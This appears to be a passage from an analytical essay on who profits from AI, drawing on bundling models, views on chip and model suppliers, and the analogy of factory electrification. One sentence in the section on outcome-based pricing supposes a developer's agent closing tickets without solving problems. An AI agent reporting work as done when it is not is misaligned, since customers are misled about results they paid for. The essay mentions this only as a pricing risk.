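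The theory's record calls for some caution. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* reports a survey of experts on 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor had used as examples. Only seven fitted all four of the theory's main elements. In 38% of cases the established firms did not founder, which should encourage today's software companies, but in 39% the experts doubted that the established firms could have responded at all. The 6% figure comes from a single industry, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. The 2015 article attributes Blockbuster's collapse to its failure to respond effectively to Netflix, but doesn't mention that Blockbuster's response was beating Netflix for a few months.

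### Selling the suite and the assistant together

A firm with several products can also sell them together for one price, which a start-up with one product cannot do. Microsoft led the move from separate programs to office suites in the 1990s. Gandal et al., who studied that market, note that Microsoft also overtook Lotus in spreadsheets and WordPerfect in word processors during those years, though the timing alone cannot show how much the suite contributed.

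Bundling works best when customers want different products. Suppose a firm sells an office suite and an AI assistant to 1,000 accountants and 1,000 marketers. The table shows the most each person would pay per month.

| Customer | Suite | Assistant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | $30 | $6 | $36 |
| Marketer | $20 | $18 | $38 |

If the firm sells the products separately, its best price for the suite is $20, because 2,000 sales at $20 bring in $40,000, while 1,000 sales at $30 bring in only $30,000. Its best price for the assistant is $18, which only the marketers will pay, and those sales add $18,000 for a total of $58,000. A bundle at $36 sells to everybody and brings in $72,000.

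That is $14,000 more, but only $6,000 of it is new value, from accountants who now have an assistant worth $6 to each of them. The other $8,000 is value that customers used to keep. When the suite cost $20, each accountant came out $10 ahead, because it was worth $30 to them. With the bundle, accountants keep nothing and marketers keep $2 each.

In the example so far, the assistant costs nothing to run. That is nearly true of ordinary software, and *Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1996) starts from the same assumption. It shows that a monopolist who bundles enough goods can capture almost all of their value if customers' tastes for each good are independent of one another. A customer may value one item highly and another very little, but these differences average out over a large bundle, so nearly everyone values the whole at about the same amount. The paper also proves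 that bundling becomes less profitable than selling the goods separately if each good costs enough to supply.

AI adds such a cost. Suppose everyone who has the assistant uses it, and each user costs the firm the same amount every month. As a third option, the firm could sell two plans, the suite alone for $30 and the suite with the assistant for $38. Accountants would choose the cheaper plan and marketers the more expensive one. The next table shows the firm's monthly profit before its other expenses.

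| Cost per assistant user | Separate sale | One bundle | Two plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $58,000 | $72,000 | $68,000 |
| $3 | $55,000 | $66,000 | $65,000 |
| $8 | $50,000 | $56,000 | $60,000 |
| $15 | $43,000 | $42,000 | $53,000 |

The single bundle is best only while the assistant costs less than $4. Including the assistant lets the firm charge each accountant $6 more, but the common price means it must charge each marketer $2 less, so it gains $4 for each pair of one accountant and one marketer. If the assistant costs more than that, the firm should keep it out of the basic plan. Above $14, even selling separately is more profitable than the bundle.

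If the assistant cost between $6 and $14 per user to run, a firm that had ruled out offering two plans would still prefer bundling the assistant to selling it separately, even though each accountant's assistant would cost more to run than it is worth to them. Bakos and Brynjolfsson found a similar range in their model, where bundling is profitable for the seller but wastes resources.

Usage varies widely. If 95 of every 100 users cost the firm $1 a month each and the other five cost $80 each, the average is $4.95, and the five heavy users make a single bundle for everyone a mistake. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) notes that one complex query to a reasoning model, which generates a long chain of text before it answers, can cost several dollars. At Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million tokens, a query that produces 120,000 tokens costs $3.

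An AI feature costs almost nothing to run when nobody uses it, whereas an unwanted item in a box of physical goods still costs money to make. Customers are expensive when they use the assistant often but don't value it much. Design also affects cost, because automatic features such as Superhuman's email summaries cost money even when nobody reads them.

A firm can limit the damage by capping use or charging for the excess, and many do. In *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, Gupta (2026) looked at the prices of AI companies on a Forbes list in September 2026. Of the 29 products with public pricing, 16 were subscriptions with a usage quota. Established products in the sample kept their price per seat and added usage meters. GitHub, for example, sells allowances of "premium requests" for its coding assistant, and the workspace program Notion sells AI credits on top of its seats.

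Cheaper models would make simple bundles attractive again, but *The Headless Firm* (2026) gives two reasons why the cost may persist. As tokens get cheaper, people use more of them by asking for more elaborate reasoning. And if an AI signs contracts or moves money, the expected cost of its mistakes grows with the number of tasks and may far exceed the cost of computing.

### Spell-checkers, phone cameras and Dropbox

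Several useful inventions have become features of other products. People once bought spell-checkers as separate programs, until the makers of word processors built them in. Phone makers did the same with cheap digital cameras. Hardly anyone now chooses a word processor for its spell-checker, because they all have one that is good enough, so makers cannot charge extra for it. But phone makers still advertise their cameras, because buyers can see that some are better and will pay more for them.

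Dropbox is the best-known case of a powerful person, Steve Jobs, dismissing a product as a feature. Forbes, as quoted by Gruber (2011), dates the founders' meeting with Jobs to December 2009, while Business Insider's *'You either got Chill Steve or Very Mean Steve'* puts it in 2011. Gruber adds that, by the founders' account, Apple had wanted to buy the company. According to the Forbes profile, Barret's *Dropbox*, Jobs later suggested visiting Dropbox's office. Drew Houston, one of the founders, proposed meeting elsewhere so that Apple wouldn't see too much, and Jobs went quiet. In June 2011 Jobs presented iCloud and criticised Dropbox by name.

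Dropbox survived, and Business Insider later reported that it had more than 500 million users and over $1 billion in annualised revenue. The company listed its shares in 2018. Its revenue was large for a feature, but worked out at about $2 a year per user, so most people were presumably using the free version. Dropbox has since moved on from synchronising files. Sequoia Capital's *Dropbox ft. Drew Houston* describes it as a company that organises material stored online and uses AI to search that material.

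Jobs may have been right that file storage is a feature and still wrong about Dropbox's prospects. Dropbox probably survived partly because it worked on almost any device, while Apple built iCloud mainly for its own. A firm that adds a function to its own product often has little interest in making it work with a competitor's, which leaves room for an independent company. Grammarly similarly sells writing help that works across many programs, decades after spell-checkers became a feature of word processors.

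### When every rival adds the same feature

The main objection to the argument is that a feature can be essential and still earn its maker nothing extra. Royal Crown, a small drinks company, was the first to sell cola in a can and the first to sell diet cola. Teece reports that Coca-Cola and Pepsi copied both ideas almost at once and left Royal Crown with no significant advantage. AI features look easy to copy too. Sacra's *Bundled AI Squeezes Standalones* describes the writing functions of Notion, Grammarly, Microsoft and Google as increasingly similar.

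Suppose two firms each sell a word processor to 1,000 customers at $20 a month, and neither can raise its price without losing them to the other. An AI feature would cost $3 per customer to run. If only one firm adds it, half of the other firm's customers switch.

| Who adds the feature | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| First firm only | $25,500 | $10,000 |
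| Second firm only | $10,000 | $25,500 |
| Both | $17,000 | $17,000 |

Each firm earns more by adding the feature, whatever the other does, so both add it and both earn $3,000 less than before. The customers get the AI for free. Each firm is still right to spend the money, because without the feature it would earn only $10,000 while its rival had it, which is $7,000 less than it earns when both have it. The feature therefore pays compared with being the only firm that lacks it, but not compared with a world without AI. A company's accounts won't show the benefit, because they record the cost of the feature but not the customers who would have left without it.

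Established firms may still keep some of the gain where competition is weak. EQT's *Why AI Value Won't Just Accrue to Foundational Models* argues that firms in such industries can keep what AI saves them, while firms in crowded ones have to pass it on through lower prices. Its example is Waystar, which processes American hospitals' insurance claims and has long-standing links to insurers that a newcomer would struggle to reproduce. EQT, a private equity firm, has invested in Waystar, so it has reason to like this conclusion. But it also reports that shares in Asana, HubSpot, Atlassian, Salesforce and Adobe, which all promoted AI features, had each fallen more than 20% in 2025. Share prices fall for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think adding AI was enough to justify the earlier prices.

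The software blogger apiguy (2026) makes a related criticism of Slack's owner, Salesforce, in *30 features wont fix slack*. He calls the 30 new features Salesforce announced for Slack "a retention play", useful for keeping customers while the company builds something new. He thinks Salesforce has the customers, data and money to launch a product designed around AI, but is losing this advantage. In 2015, Christensen, Raynor and McDonald similarly advised established firms to keep improving the existing product for its best customers and to set up a separate division to pursue the disruptive one.

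## The arguments for model developers, for chip suppliers and for users

The two arguments so far are about companies that sell software to end customers. Such a company could be right about features or new products and still pass most of its revenue to its model and chip suppliers, or leave most of the benefit with its customers. Each of these predictions has serious supporters.

### Better agents and scarce computing

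SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, made the boldest case for model developers in May 2026. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) argue that hardware and power suppliers took all the profit from AI between 2023 and 2025, first Nvidia, then power companies, then memory makers. Model developers had poor gross margins because, for most people, a chatbot was only a slightly better search engine.

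SemiAnalysis dates the change to December 2025, when AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, began to work well. It estimates that over the next few months Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $44 billion, and its gross margin on inference from 38% to over 70%. Customers paid because agents saved them hours of skilled work. SemiAnalysis itself was spending about 30% as much on tokens as on its staff.

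The hardware cost of producing a token also fell by about 90% between Nvidia's older H100 chips and its GB300 chips. With each chip in its best set-up, the GB300 produces about 17 times as many tokens per second as the H100 but costs only about 70% more to own and run.

Customers were paying less than the list prices suggest. Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.7 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. But an agent rereads the same material at every step, and Anthropic charges only $0.50 per million for input it has kept from an earlier step. SemiAnalysis's agents read about 300 tokens for each one they wrote, and more than 90% of that input qualified for the lower price. Nishball and colleagues put the average at $0.99 per million tokens. Anthropic could earn a higher margin at that price because its costs had fallen even further.

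Competitors may not undercut such margins, Nishball and colleagues argue, because cheaper open-weight models are still noticeably worse at real office work and no developer has enough computing power to serve the whole market. The shortage of computing power can protect margins even if the models are identical. In the earlier example, an AI tool saves a customer $100 and costs $10 to supply. If 100 customers want it and three sellers can each serve 30, every seller sells out at $99. A seller that cut its price to $80 would gain nothing, because it couldn't serve any more customers. If each could serve 60, any two could supply everybody, and sellers would undercut each other until the price was near $10.

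In *The Year the Commodity Layer Ate the Stack*, Qiu compares model developers to oil refiners between 2005 and 2008. Refiners had earned less than $10 a barrel for years, but demand rose faster than anyone could build refineries, and the American refiner Valero's margin passed $20. Such shortages end when new refineries open. Qiu thinks the developers' advantage could last longer, because a lead in model quality also depends on training data and years of engineering. Qiu would abandon the thesis if customers could send demanding work to cheaper models without getting worse results.

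The developers' profits also depend on their suppliers charging less than they could. Nishball and colleagues calculate that a cloud company must charge about $4.92 an hour for one of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after the GB300, to earn its usual return. A customer training a model could pay up to about $12.25 an hour before the older chips became better value. That leaves more than $7 an hour to bargain over, and Nvidia could take a good part of it by raising its prices. Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia could raise them by about 40% and still leave both the cloud companies and their customers better off than with the older chips.

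SemiAnalysis suggests that Nvidia has held back on price to avoid antitrust trouble and to give customers less reason to try other chips. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, has long preferred steady relationships to the highest price, and SemiAnalysis calls this a strategic error. If the two companies took its advice, some of the profit would move back down the stack to them.

### From tokens to "digital workers"

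Narayanan and Kapur also expect model developers to do well, but not by selling tokens. They think the shortage of computing is temporary, and that competition will then push the price of inference towards its marginal cost. Selling more tokens would not, in their view, make up for this. They take the $4–8 trillion that companies may invest in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s and assume that the industry must recover it within five years from a net margin of 5%. This would take revenue of $16–32 trillion a year, or up to about a quarter of the world's annual output.

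That calculation overstates the difficulty. Net margin is what remains after all costs, including each year's share of the cost of equipment, so Narayanan and Kapur count the cost of data centres twice. An airline with a net margin of 3% has already deducted the year's wear on its aircraft. Thin margins would still be a poor reward for risking trillions of dollars, but the industry would need far less than $32 trillion a year to recover its investment.

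They see two ways out. One developer might pull so far ahead that it had the market to itself, which they consider highly implausible. More likely, developers could sell something other than raw inference, as IBM turned to services when computer hardware became a commodity. OpenAI already earns most of its revenue from ChatGPT, a finished product, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has grown very quickly. Both companies are also moving into business software that uses a customer's own records, where Microsoft is a dangerous rival. They send engineers to customers and work with consulting firms to redesign how those customers operate.

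The most ambitious product is the "digital worker", an agent that a company treats as a member of staff. Narayanan and Kapur regard Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first from a major developer. Sellers of digital workers compete for what companies spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software. An agent that worked with every team would also pick up knowledge that nobody had written down, until it became "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired". Narayanan and Kapur expect companies to resist the idea for that reason.

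All these products give customers reasons to stay that a model alone doesn't. Narayanan and Kapur describe five kinds of protection from competitors, or "moats", and find problems with all of them.

**Embedding.** A system used every day in a company accumulates the company's documents, past conversations, procedures and tests, which a rival with an equally good model would lack at the start. But much of the most useful data sits in older systems from firms such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, where AI developers cannot easily reach it. A developer could instead supply the software that coordinates agents across those systems. If open standards make that software easy to replace, however, the profit may go to the customers and whoever sets up the agents.

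**Ecosystem.** AI does not yet have network effects as strong as those behind Windows, and Claude has too few add-ons to keep customers from leaving. A developer could also improve its models by training them on customers' private data, which would attract more customers and bring in more data. Most companies refuse to allow this, but Narayanan and Kapur point out that a developer needs only one willing customer in each industry to get started.

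To keep customers, developers can offer long contracts, prepaid credits and discounts for a promised level of spending. But large customers employ experienced buyers who will insist on the right to take their data elsewhere, and antitrust regulators can easily spot restrictive contracts. Bundling is more powerful, but it mostly helps Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic have no office suite to bundle with, and they often rent computing from companies that do.

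**Behaviour.** People who rely on AI may lose the ability to work without it, though this doesn't necessarily tie them to any particular developer. They may also learn habits that suit one company's product. Some become attached to a model's personality, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested at its removal. Buyers may struggle to judge the quality of AI's help with writing or advice, even after receiving it, and so stay with a name they trust, as people do with lawyers. Narayanan and Kapur admit that these effects are poorly understood and partly speculative.

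A developer could charge for results, such as a fee for each customer complaint its agent resolves. This is a way to collect more money from customers who already find it hard to leave. It also requires both sides to agree on what counts as a result. A customer might put three complaints into one ticket to save on fees, and the developer might close tickets without solving the problem. AI developers don't yet know their customers' businesses well enough to prevent this.

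Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, expect coalitions of cloud companies and model developers to lock in customers. They argue that the way companies spread the cost of computing hardware over time in their accounts hides the cost of replacing it. A coalition can therefore charge low prices that look sustainable, win business customers while they are still choosing suppliers, and keep them when better alternatives appear. It would then hardly matter that models were interchangeable, because customers would be tied to the products around them.

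Established software companies already have much of what Narayanan and Kapur recommend, including the customer's data, long contracts and staff trained on their products. If the two are right about how to make money from AI, OpenAI and Anthropic will have to displace firms like Microsoft or build an equally strong position alongside them.

### Chips below the model, organisations above it

Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, doubt that model developers can keep much of the profit from AI, because their customers can switch to another supplier at once and their own suppliers each dominate a market. They expect the profit to go instead to makers of chips and memory and to organisations that can put AI to work.

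Chip manufacturing, the layer below the model, is a real bottleneck. TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips with a set of manufacturing processes called N3, which until recently served mainly phones and personal computers. In 2026, Nvidia, Google and Amazon were moving their main AI chips to N3. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, which Garicano and Saa-Requejo rely on, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) projected that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years because it must build new cleanrooms before it can install more machines. Even if phone makers gave up a quarter of their N3 production, Nvidia could make only about 700,000 more Rubin chips, and it would still have to find memory for them.

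Memory is scarce for a related reason. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less of the ordinary kind. Chiam and colleagues found that ordinary memory had become so expensive that it was about as profitable to make as the fast kind, so AI companies would probably have to pay more to get extra supplies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the business, and Nvidia and the big cloud companies have supply contracts that newcomers could not match for years.

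Garicano and Saa-Requejo conclude that the profits from the shortage go to TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers. But they add that TSMC and Nvidia charge far less than buyers would pay, because they want the market to grow and expect to earn more from it later. These lower prices leave part of the chips' value with the buyers, which is why Nishball and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. Memory makers fit Garicano and Saa-Requejo's thesis better, since memory prices had risen sixfold in a year by May 2026.

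They have another reason to doubt that developers will keep their profits, even though Anthropic was expecting an operating profit when they wrote. A developer has to keep spending on the next model or its rivals will catch up. By the estimate they use, the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, if a leading model costs $100 million to train today, its equivalent in five years will cost about $8 billion.

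Garicano and Saa-Requejo use the example of EMI's CAT scanner, which Teece had used to show why training and servicing matter. They instead blame EMI's failure on the cost of competing, because the company put all its revenue from the scanner back into staying ahead.

Other accounts add more causes. Prospect's *Scanner in the works* mentions poor patent protection in the United States and American government attempts to slow orders for the scanner. It also describes managers who bought the Blackpool Tower and a restaurant chain while the medical business had no full-time boss. According to the industrial history site Grace's Guide, EMI left the scanner business in 1980, a year after the electrical company Thorn took it over, because competition was too strong for it to make a profit. Because there are so many possible causes, EMI's case is weak evidence that research spending was to blame.

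The other half of the thesis is about what happens once a customer has a good model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo imagine a tax agency that wants AI to detect fraud. Existing models can read old files, compare tax returns and pick out anomalies. But the agency must legally justify every decision against a taxpayer and defend it on appeal, and a more intelligent model helps little with that. Someone has to redesign the procedure and have the power to make colleagues follow it.

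They see the same problem in American hospitals, which received $27 billion of public money, starting in 2009, to replace paper records with electronic ones. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half the day on the records and a quarter with patients. The hospitals had bought the technology without learning how to organise work around it.

This is good evidence that organisations, rather than models, often limit what AI can achieve, but it doesn't show that organisations will keep the profit. A tax authority sells nothing, so any gain goes to the public. If two insurers both reorganise successfully, they may compete the savings away, like the two word-processor firms that added the same feature. An organisation keeps the gain only while its rivals cannot do the same. The best argument that some organisations will profit is therefore that reorganising is difficult, which also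 makes it hard to copy.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo concede that developers might escape through learning, as Google did when more searches improved its results, which in turn attracted more searches. They think this could happen in coding. In most other fields, they argue, the useful data stays on the customer's servers and contracts usually forbid developers to train on it. In an earlier interview with the research group Epoch AI, Garicano gave another exception, which is that an AI system becomes harder to leave if it remembers its users. This closely resembles Narayanan and Kapur's first kind of protection, and Garicano wants regulators to prevent it by making people's data easy to move.

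Narayanan and Kapur agree with much of this, including the importance of organisations, but they object that Garicano and Saa-Requejo treat developers as if they could only sell models. A developer that sends its own engineers to redesign a tax authority's procedures is working in the layer where Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the profit to be.

### How little innovators usually keep

These writers all disagree about who will profit from AI. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 that innovators in American businesses outside farming had kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations as profit, and that nearly all the rest had gone to buyers through lower prices.

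NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises Nordhaus's method, which counts only "Schumpeterian profits", those beyond the normal return on investment and risk. The more of the gain from a better technology innovators keep, the more their profits rise and the more slowly prices fall relative to costs. For the period from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept 7% of the benefit in the first year (α in his model), and that those profits then shrank by 20% a year (δ) as patents expired, competitors copied the idea and better products arrived.

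A simplified case shows how these combine. Suppose an invention is worth $100 a year to society for ever. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third, while the invention goes on producing $100 of value every year. Money in the future is worth less than money today, so both streams need discounting at some annual rate, r. The innovator's share of the total is then

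α × r / (r + δ).

With r at 9%, this is 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or about 2.2%. A lower discount rate would make the share smaller, because it gives more weight to later years, when the innovator receives almost nothing.

Nordhaus used his estimates to explain the dot-com bubble. He considered a case in which productivity growth in computing, software and telecommunications jumped from 5% to 15% a year after 1995. If the companies involved could keep 90% of the benefit, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, which is close to the actual rise in their share value by 2000. If they kept only as much as innovators usually had, the increase should have been about $400 billion. Investors could therefore have been right about the technology and still have overestimated the increase in the companies' value by a factor of 15.

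*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the work to major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the gains from their innovations. As the title suggests, an alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would be rich only until others learned it too and gold became cheap.

The 2.2% is an average and does not predict what one company will earn. If 95 innovators out of 100 kept 1% of the value of equally important inventions and the other five kept 25%, the average would also be 2.2%. The share also differs by industry. Drug companies have strong patents on well-defined products and may keep a large share, while anyone can use new knowledge about forecasting the weather. The figures also end in 2001, before Google and Apple's iPhone earned some of the largest profits in business history.

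A small share can still be a large profit. If AI eventually produced benefits worth $50 trillion in today's money, innovators who captured 2.2% of them, as Nordhaus estimated, would earn $1.1 trillion on top of the normal return on their investment. His estimate is most useful as a warning against valuing AI companies by the total benefit AI might bring to the economy.

There is some direct evidence that users already keep a lot of the value from AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen payment between $1 and $500. From the answers in March 2026, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50. For 115 million users, that comes to about $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the benefit people receive beyond what they pay. AI companies'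 worldwide revenue from consumers in 2025 was around $14.2 billion.

A few enthusiasts account for much of the total, since half of users would have accepted about $11. People may also answer differently when they don't expect to lose anything. Nearly half of those surveyed used AI for work, but the comparison leaves out what businesses pay for it, so it counts some of the benefit of workplace AI without the revenue. The latest estimate from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* is $183 billion for July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

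The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about losing every AI tool at once. Someone who would want $124.50 for that might want almost nothing to give up ChatGPT if they could switch to Gemini, and only that second amount limits what OpenAI can charge. The survey found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which is consistent with people seeing them as substitutes.

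Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor, gives a reason to expect AI's inventors to receive an unusually small share of the profits. In *AI Will Not Make You Rich* (2025), an essay for the magazine Colossus, he compares AI with the shipping container. Personal computers surprised the large companies of the 1970s, so Apple had time to grow before IBM took an interest. Malcom McLean, who launched the first container ship in 1956, had no such advantage, because containers surprised nobody and every large shipping line adopted them once the idea looked workable, around 1965. The lines built too many ships and cut their rates, and McLean sold his company in 1969. Neumann can name only one other person who became rich from container shipping itself. Retailers such as IKEA and Walmart did much better, because their strategies already depended on low costs.

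Neumann thinks AI has surprised nobody either. He expects the model developers to compete until only a few remain, and most of the value to reach consumers as cheaper medical care, education and advice. His own example complicates this, since the rate war among shipping lines ended in mergers and cartels. Sea freight prices did fall dramatically, but only from about 1980, more than twenty years after McLean's first voyage.

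### Where the positions conflict

Some of these positions can be true together. Suppose AI creates $1,000 of value, users keep $950, and a model developer takes $40 of the remaining $50. Users have won by Nordhaus's measure, and the developer has won by SemiAnalysis's measure. Garicano and Saa-Requejo themselves say that competition leaves most of the new value with users. The table lists the predictions on which the positions conflict.

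| Who gains | Prediction | Who denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers, from tokens | The best models keep earning high margins on inference. | Narayanan and Kapur and Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect competition to shrink them. |
| Model developers, from products | Margins on inference shrink, but developers profit from products that customers cannot easily leave. | Nishball and colleagues deny that the margins will shrink. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that developers can lock customers in. |
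| Chip and memory makers | Suppliers take the profit from the shortage, and developers are left with little. | Nishball and colleagues say developers take most of it while Nvidia and TSMC hold their prices down. |
| Organisations that use AI | Redesigning work pays better than having the newest model. | Nishball and colleagues say the newest models are worth a large premium. |
| Users | Competition passes nearly all the gain to customers, and few inventors or investors get rich. | Nishball and colleagues expect scarcity to protect developers' profits, and Narayanan and Kapur expect lock-in to do so. |

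## What electrification shows about adding versus redesigning

Writers who expect more from redesigning work than from adding AI to it often cite the electrification of factories. American manufacturers began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David used this delay in *Computer and Dynamo* to help explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. If the comparison holds for AI, companies that add it to old products and procedures should expect modest results until they redesign them.

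### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove everything. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned metal "line shafts", usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected them to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Belts also ran between storeys through holes that could let a fire spread. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were working, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

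Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power. At first they usually replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, was driving 1,200 looms through shafts and belts, with cheap electricity from a dam upriver. The motor was the equivalent of an AI feature, because it gave the mill a new source of power without changing how it wove cloth.

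The next step was group drive, in which a motor and a short shaft served each group of machines. A factory could put related machines together and switch off a department that had no work. It typically burned 20–25% less coal. When a new mill in Columbia, South Carolina, needed power in 1893, two suppliers proposed large motors to turn line shafts. General Electric proposed 17 smaller motors for groups of machines, which would reduce the dirt in the air and the risk of fire. The mill accepted General Electric's bid, although it was the most expensive.

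Finally, unit drive gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) adds that factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings, because the walls no longer had to support the shafts. But unit drive usually cost more to install than group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's maximum load, while a shared motor only had to handle its group's average load. Together, the separate motors needed five to seven times the capacity.

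Factories stood to gain far more from raising output than from saving energy. According to Devine, energy made up about 0.5–3% of the cost of a product, so burning 25% less coal cut the total by 0.75% at most. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. He was summarising what manufacturers had said at engineers' meetings, and those with poor results may have been less willing to speak. But even a 5% gain in output would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

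Many owners did not expect this. An engineer at a motor manufacturer recalled that customers bought electric equipment because his company promised to cut their coal bills, then found larger savings elsewhere. Owners often learned that a redesign was worth trying by adding a motor to an old factory. Critics of AI features rarely consider that a company might learn the same thing from a modest feature.

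### The surge of the 1920s

The table combines Devine's figures for American manufacturing, with the two productivity measures rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machines | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

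From 1909 to 1919, the electric share rose by 28 percentage points and output per hour by 12%. Over the next ten years, the share rose by 25 points and output per hour by 72%. Since electrification advanced about as much in both decades, Devine and David look for the explanation in how factories used their motors. The last column fits their account. Capital per unit of output had been rising, but it began to fall just as factories were supposedly getting rid of heavy shafts and idle time.

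David and Wright report a similar break in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. After growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades, it grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, so a few industries cannot explain the increase.

Nobody at the time counted how many factories used each kind of drive, so Devine has to infer that unit drive took over in the 1920s from engineering debates and textbooks, the slow redesign of machine tools to suit motors, and the growth of electric utilities. Power capacity per unit of capital also rose by about 36% in the 1920s, which is consistent with every machine getting its own motor. But much else changed in America after the First World War, so the timing alone cannot prove that new layouts caused the surge.

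### A test in cotton mills

*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses reports from North Carolina's labour department on 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Mills that adopted electricity raised their output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that did not. Damron compared each mill with its own record in other years, so a lasting advantage such as a better site cannot explain the result.

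He then separated mills that used only electricity from those that combined it with steam or water. The all-electric mills produced about 11% more per worker than mills without electricity. For the partly electric mills the difference was about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero.

This is good evidence that adding a technology can achieve much less than switching to it completely, but it's only indirect evidence about redesign. Damron knew what powered each mill but not how its floor was laid out, and an all-electric mill could still have driven its machines from long shafts. This second comparison also didn't measure each mill against its own past, so the all-electric mills may have done better because they were newer. He credits the gain to rearrangement largely by elimination. Electrified mills had more power and more spindles per worker, but these explained little of the gain, and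 he found no sign that the mills ran more night shifts or made better cloth.

### The productivity J-curve

Redesign can also make a technology look worse than it is. A company that reorganises pays people to write new procedures, retrain staff and clean up its data. The results may be useful for years, as a machine would be, but official statistics measure such investment poorly. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows that the statistics can therefore underestimate productivity growth in a technology's early years and overestimate it later.

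Suppose each of a firm's 100 employees produces $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's procedures around AI. Then they return to their old jobs, and everyone produces 10% more than before.

| Year | Goods produced | Redesign work, at cost | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | $0 | $100,000 |
| Years 1 and 2, each | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 |
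| Year 3 onwards | $11 million | $0 | $110,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, even though everyone is still doing useful work. From year 3 it is 10% higher than at the start, but this overstates the improvement because the firm is now using a $2 million asset that the statistics leave out. If wear on that asset and the cost of the money tied up in it come to $400,000 a year, the true gain is $600,000, or about 6%. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

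After adjusting for the unmeasured investment that accompanied computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level.

The J-curve is easy to misuse as an excuse, because one would expect productivity to dip whether a company is reorganising successfully or wasting its money. If the redesign in the example had failed, the firm would have produced the same $9 million in each of the first two years and then gone back to $10 million. The J-curve is also about how productivity is measured, whereas David and Devine argue that most of the real gains from electricity came late.

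### How much electricity explains

Electricity was not the main cause of American growth in the 1920s. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) estimate that it contributed 0.23 percentage points of the 1.63% annual growth in total factor productivity in the private economy, or about 14%. This includes the wider benefits, or spillovers, that electric motors brought to manufacturers, which they estimate were smaller than David did. They warn that economists have no agreed way to measure spillovers.

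Manufacturing made up only about a quarter of the economy, so electricity could transform factories and still account for a modest share of growth across the whole economy. Damron reports existing estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in total factor productivity within manufacturing.

David and Wright reject a purely technical explanation. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher relative to prices than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier and workers changed jobs less often. An electrified plant was easy to disrupt, which made reliable staff more valuable, so David and Wright think electrification and the change in the labor market reinforced each other.

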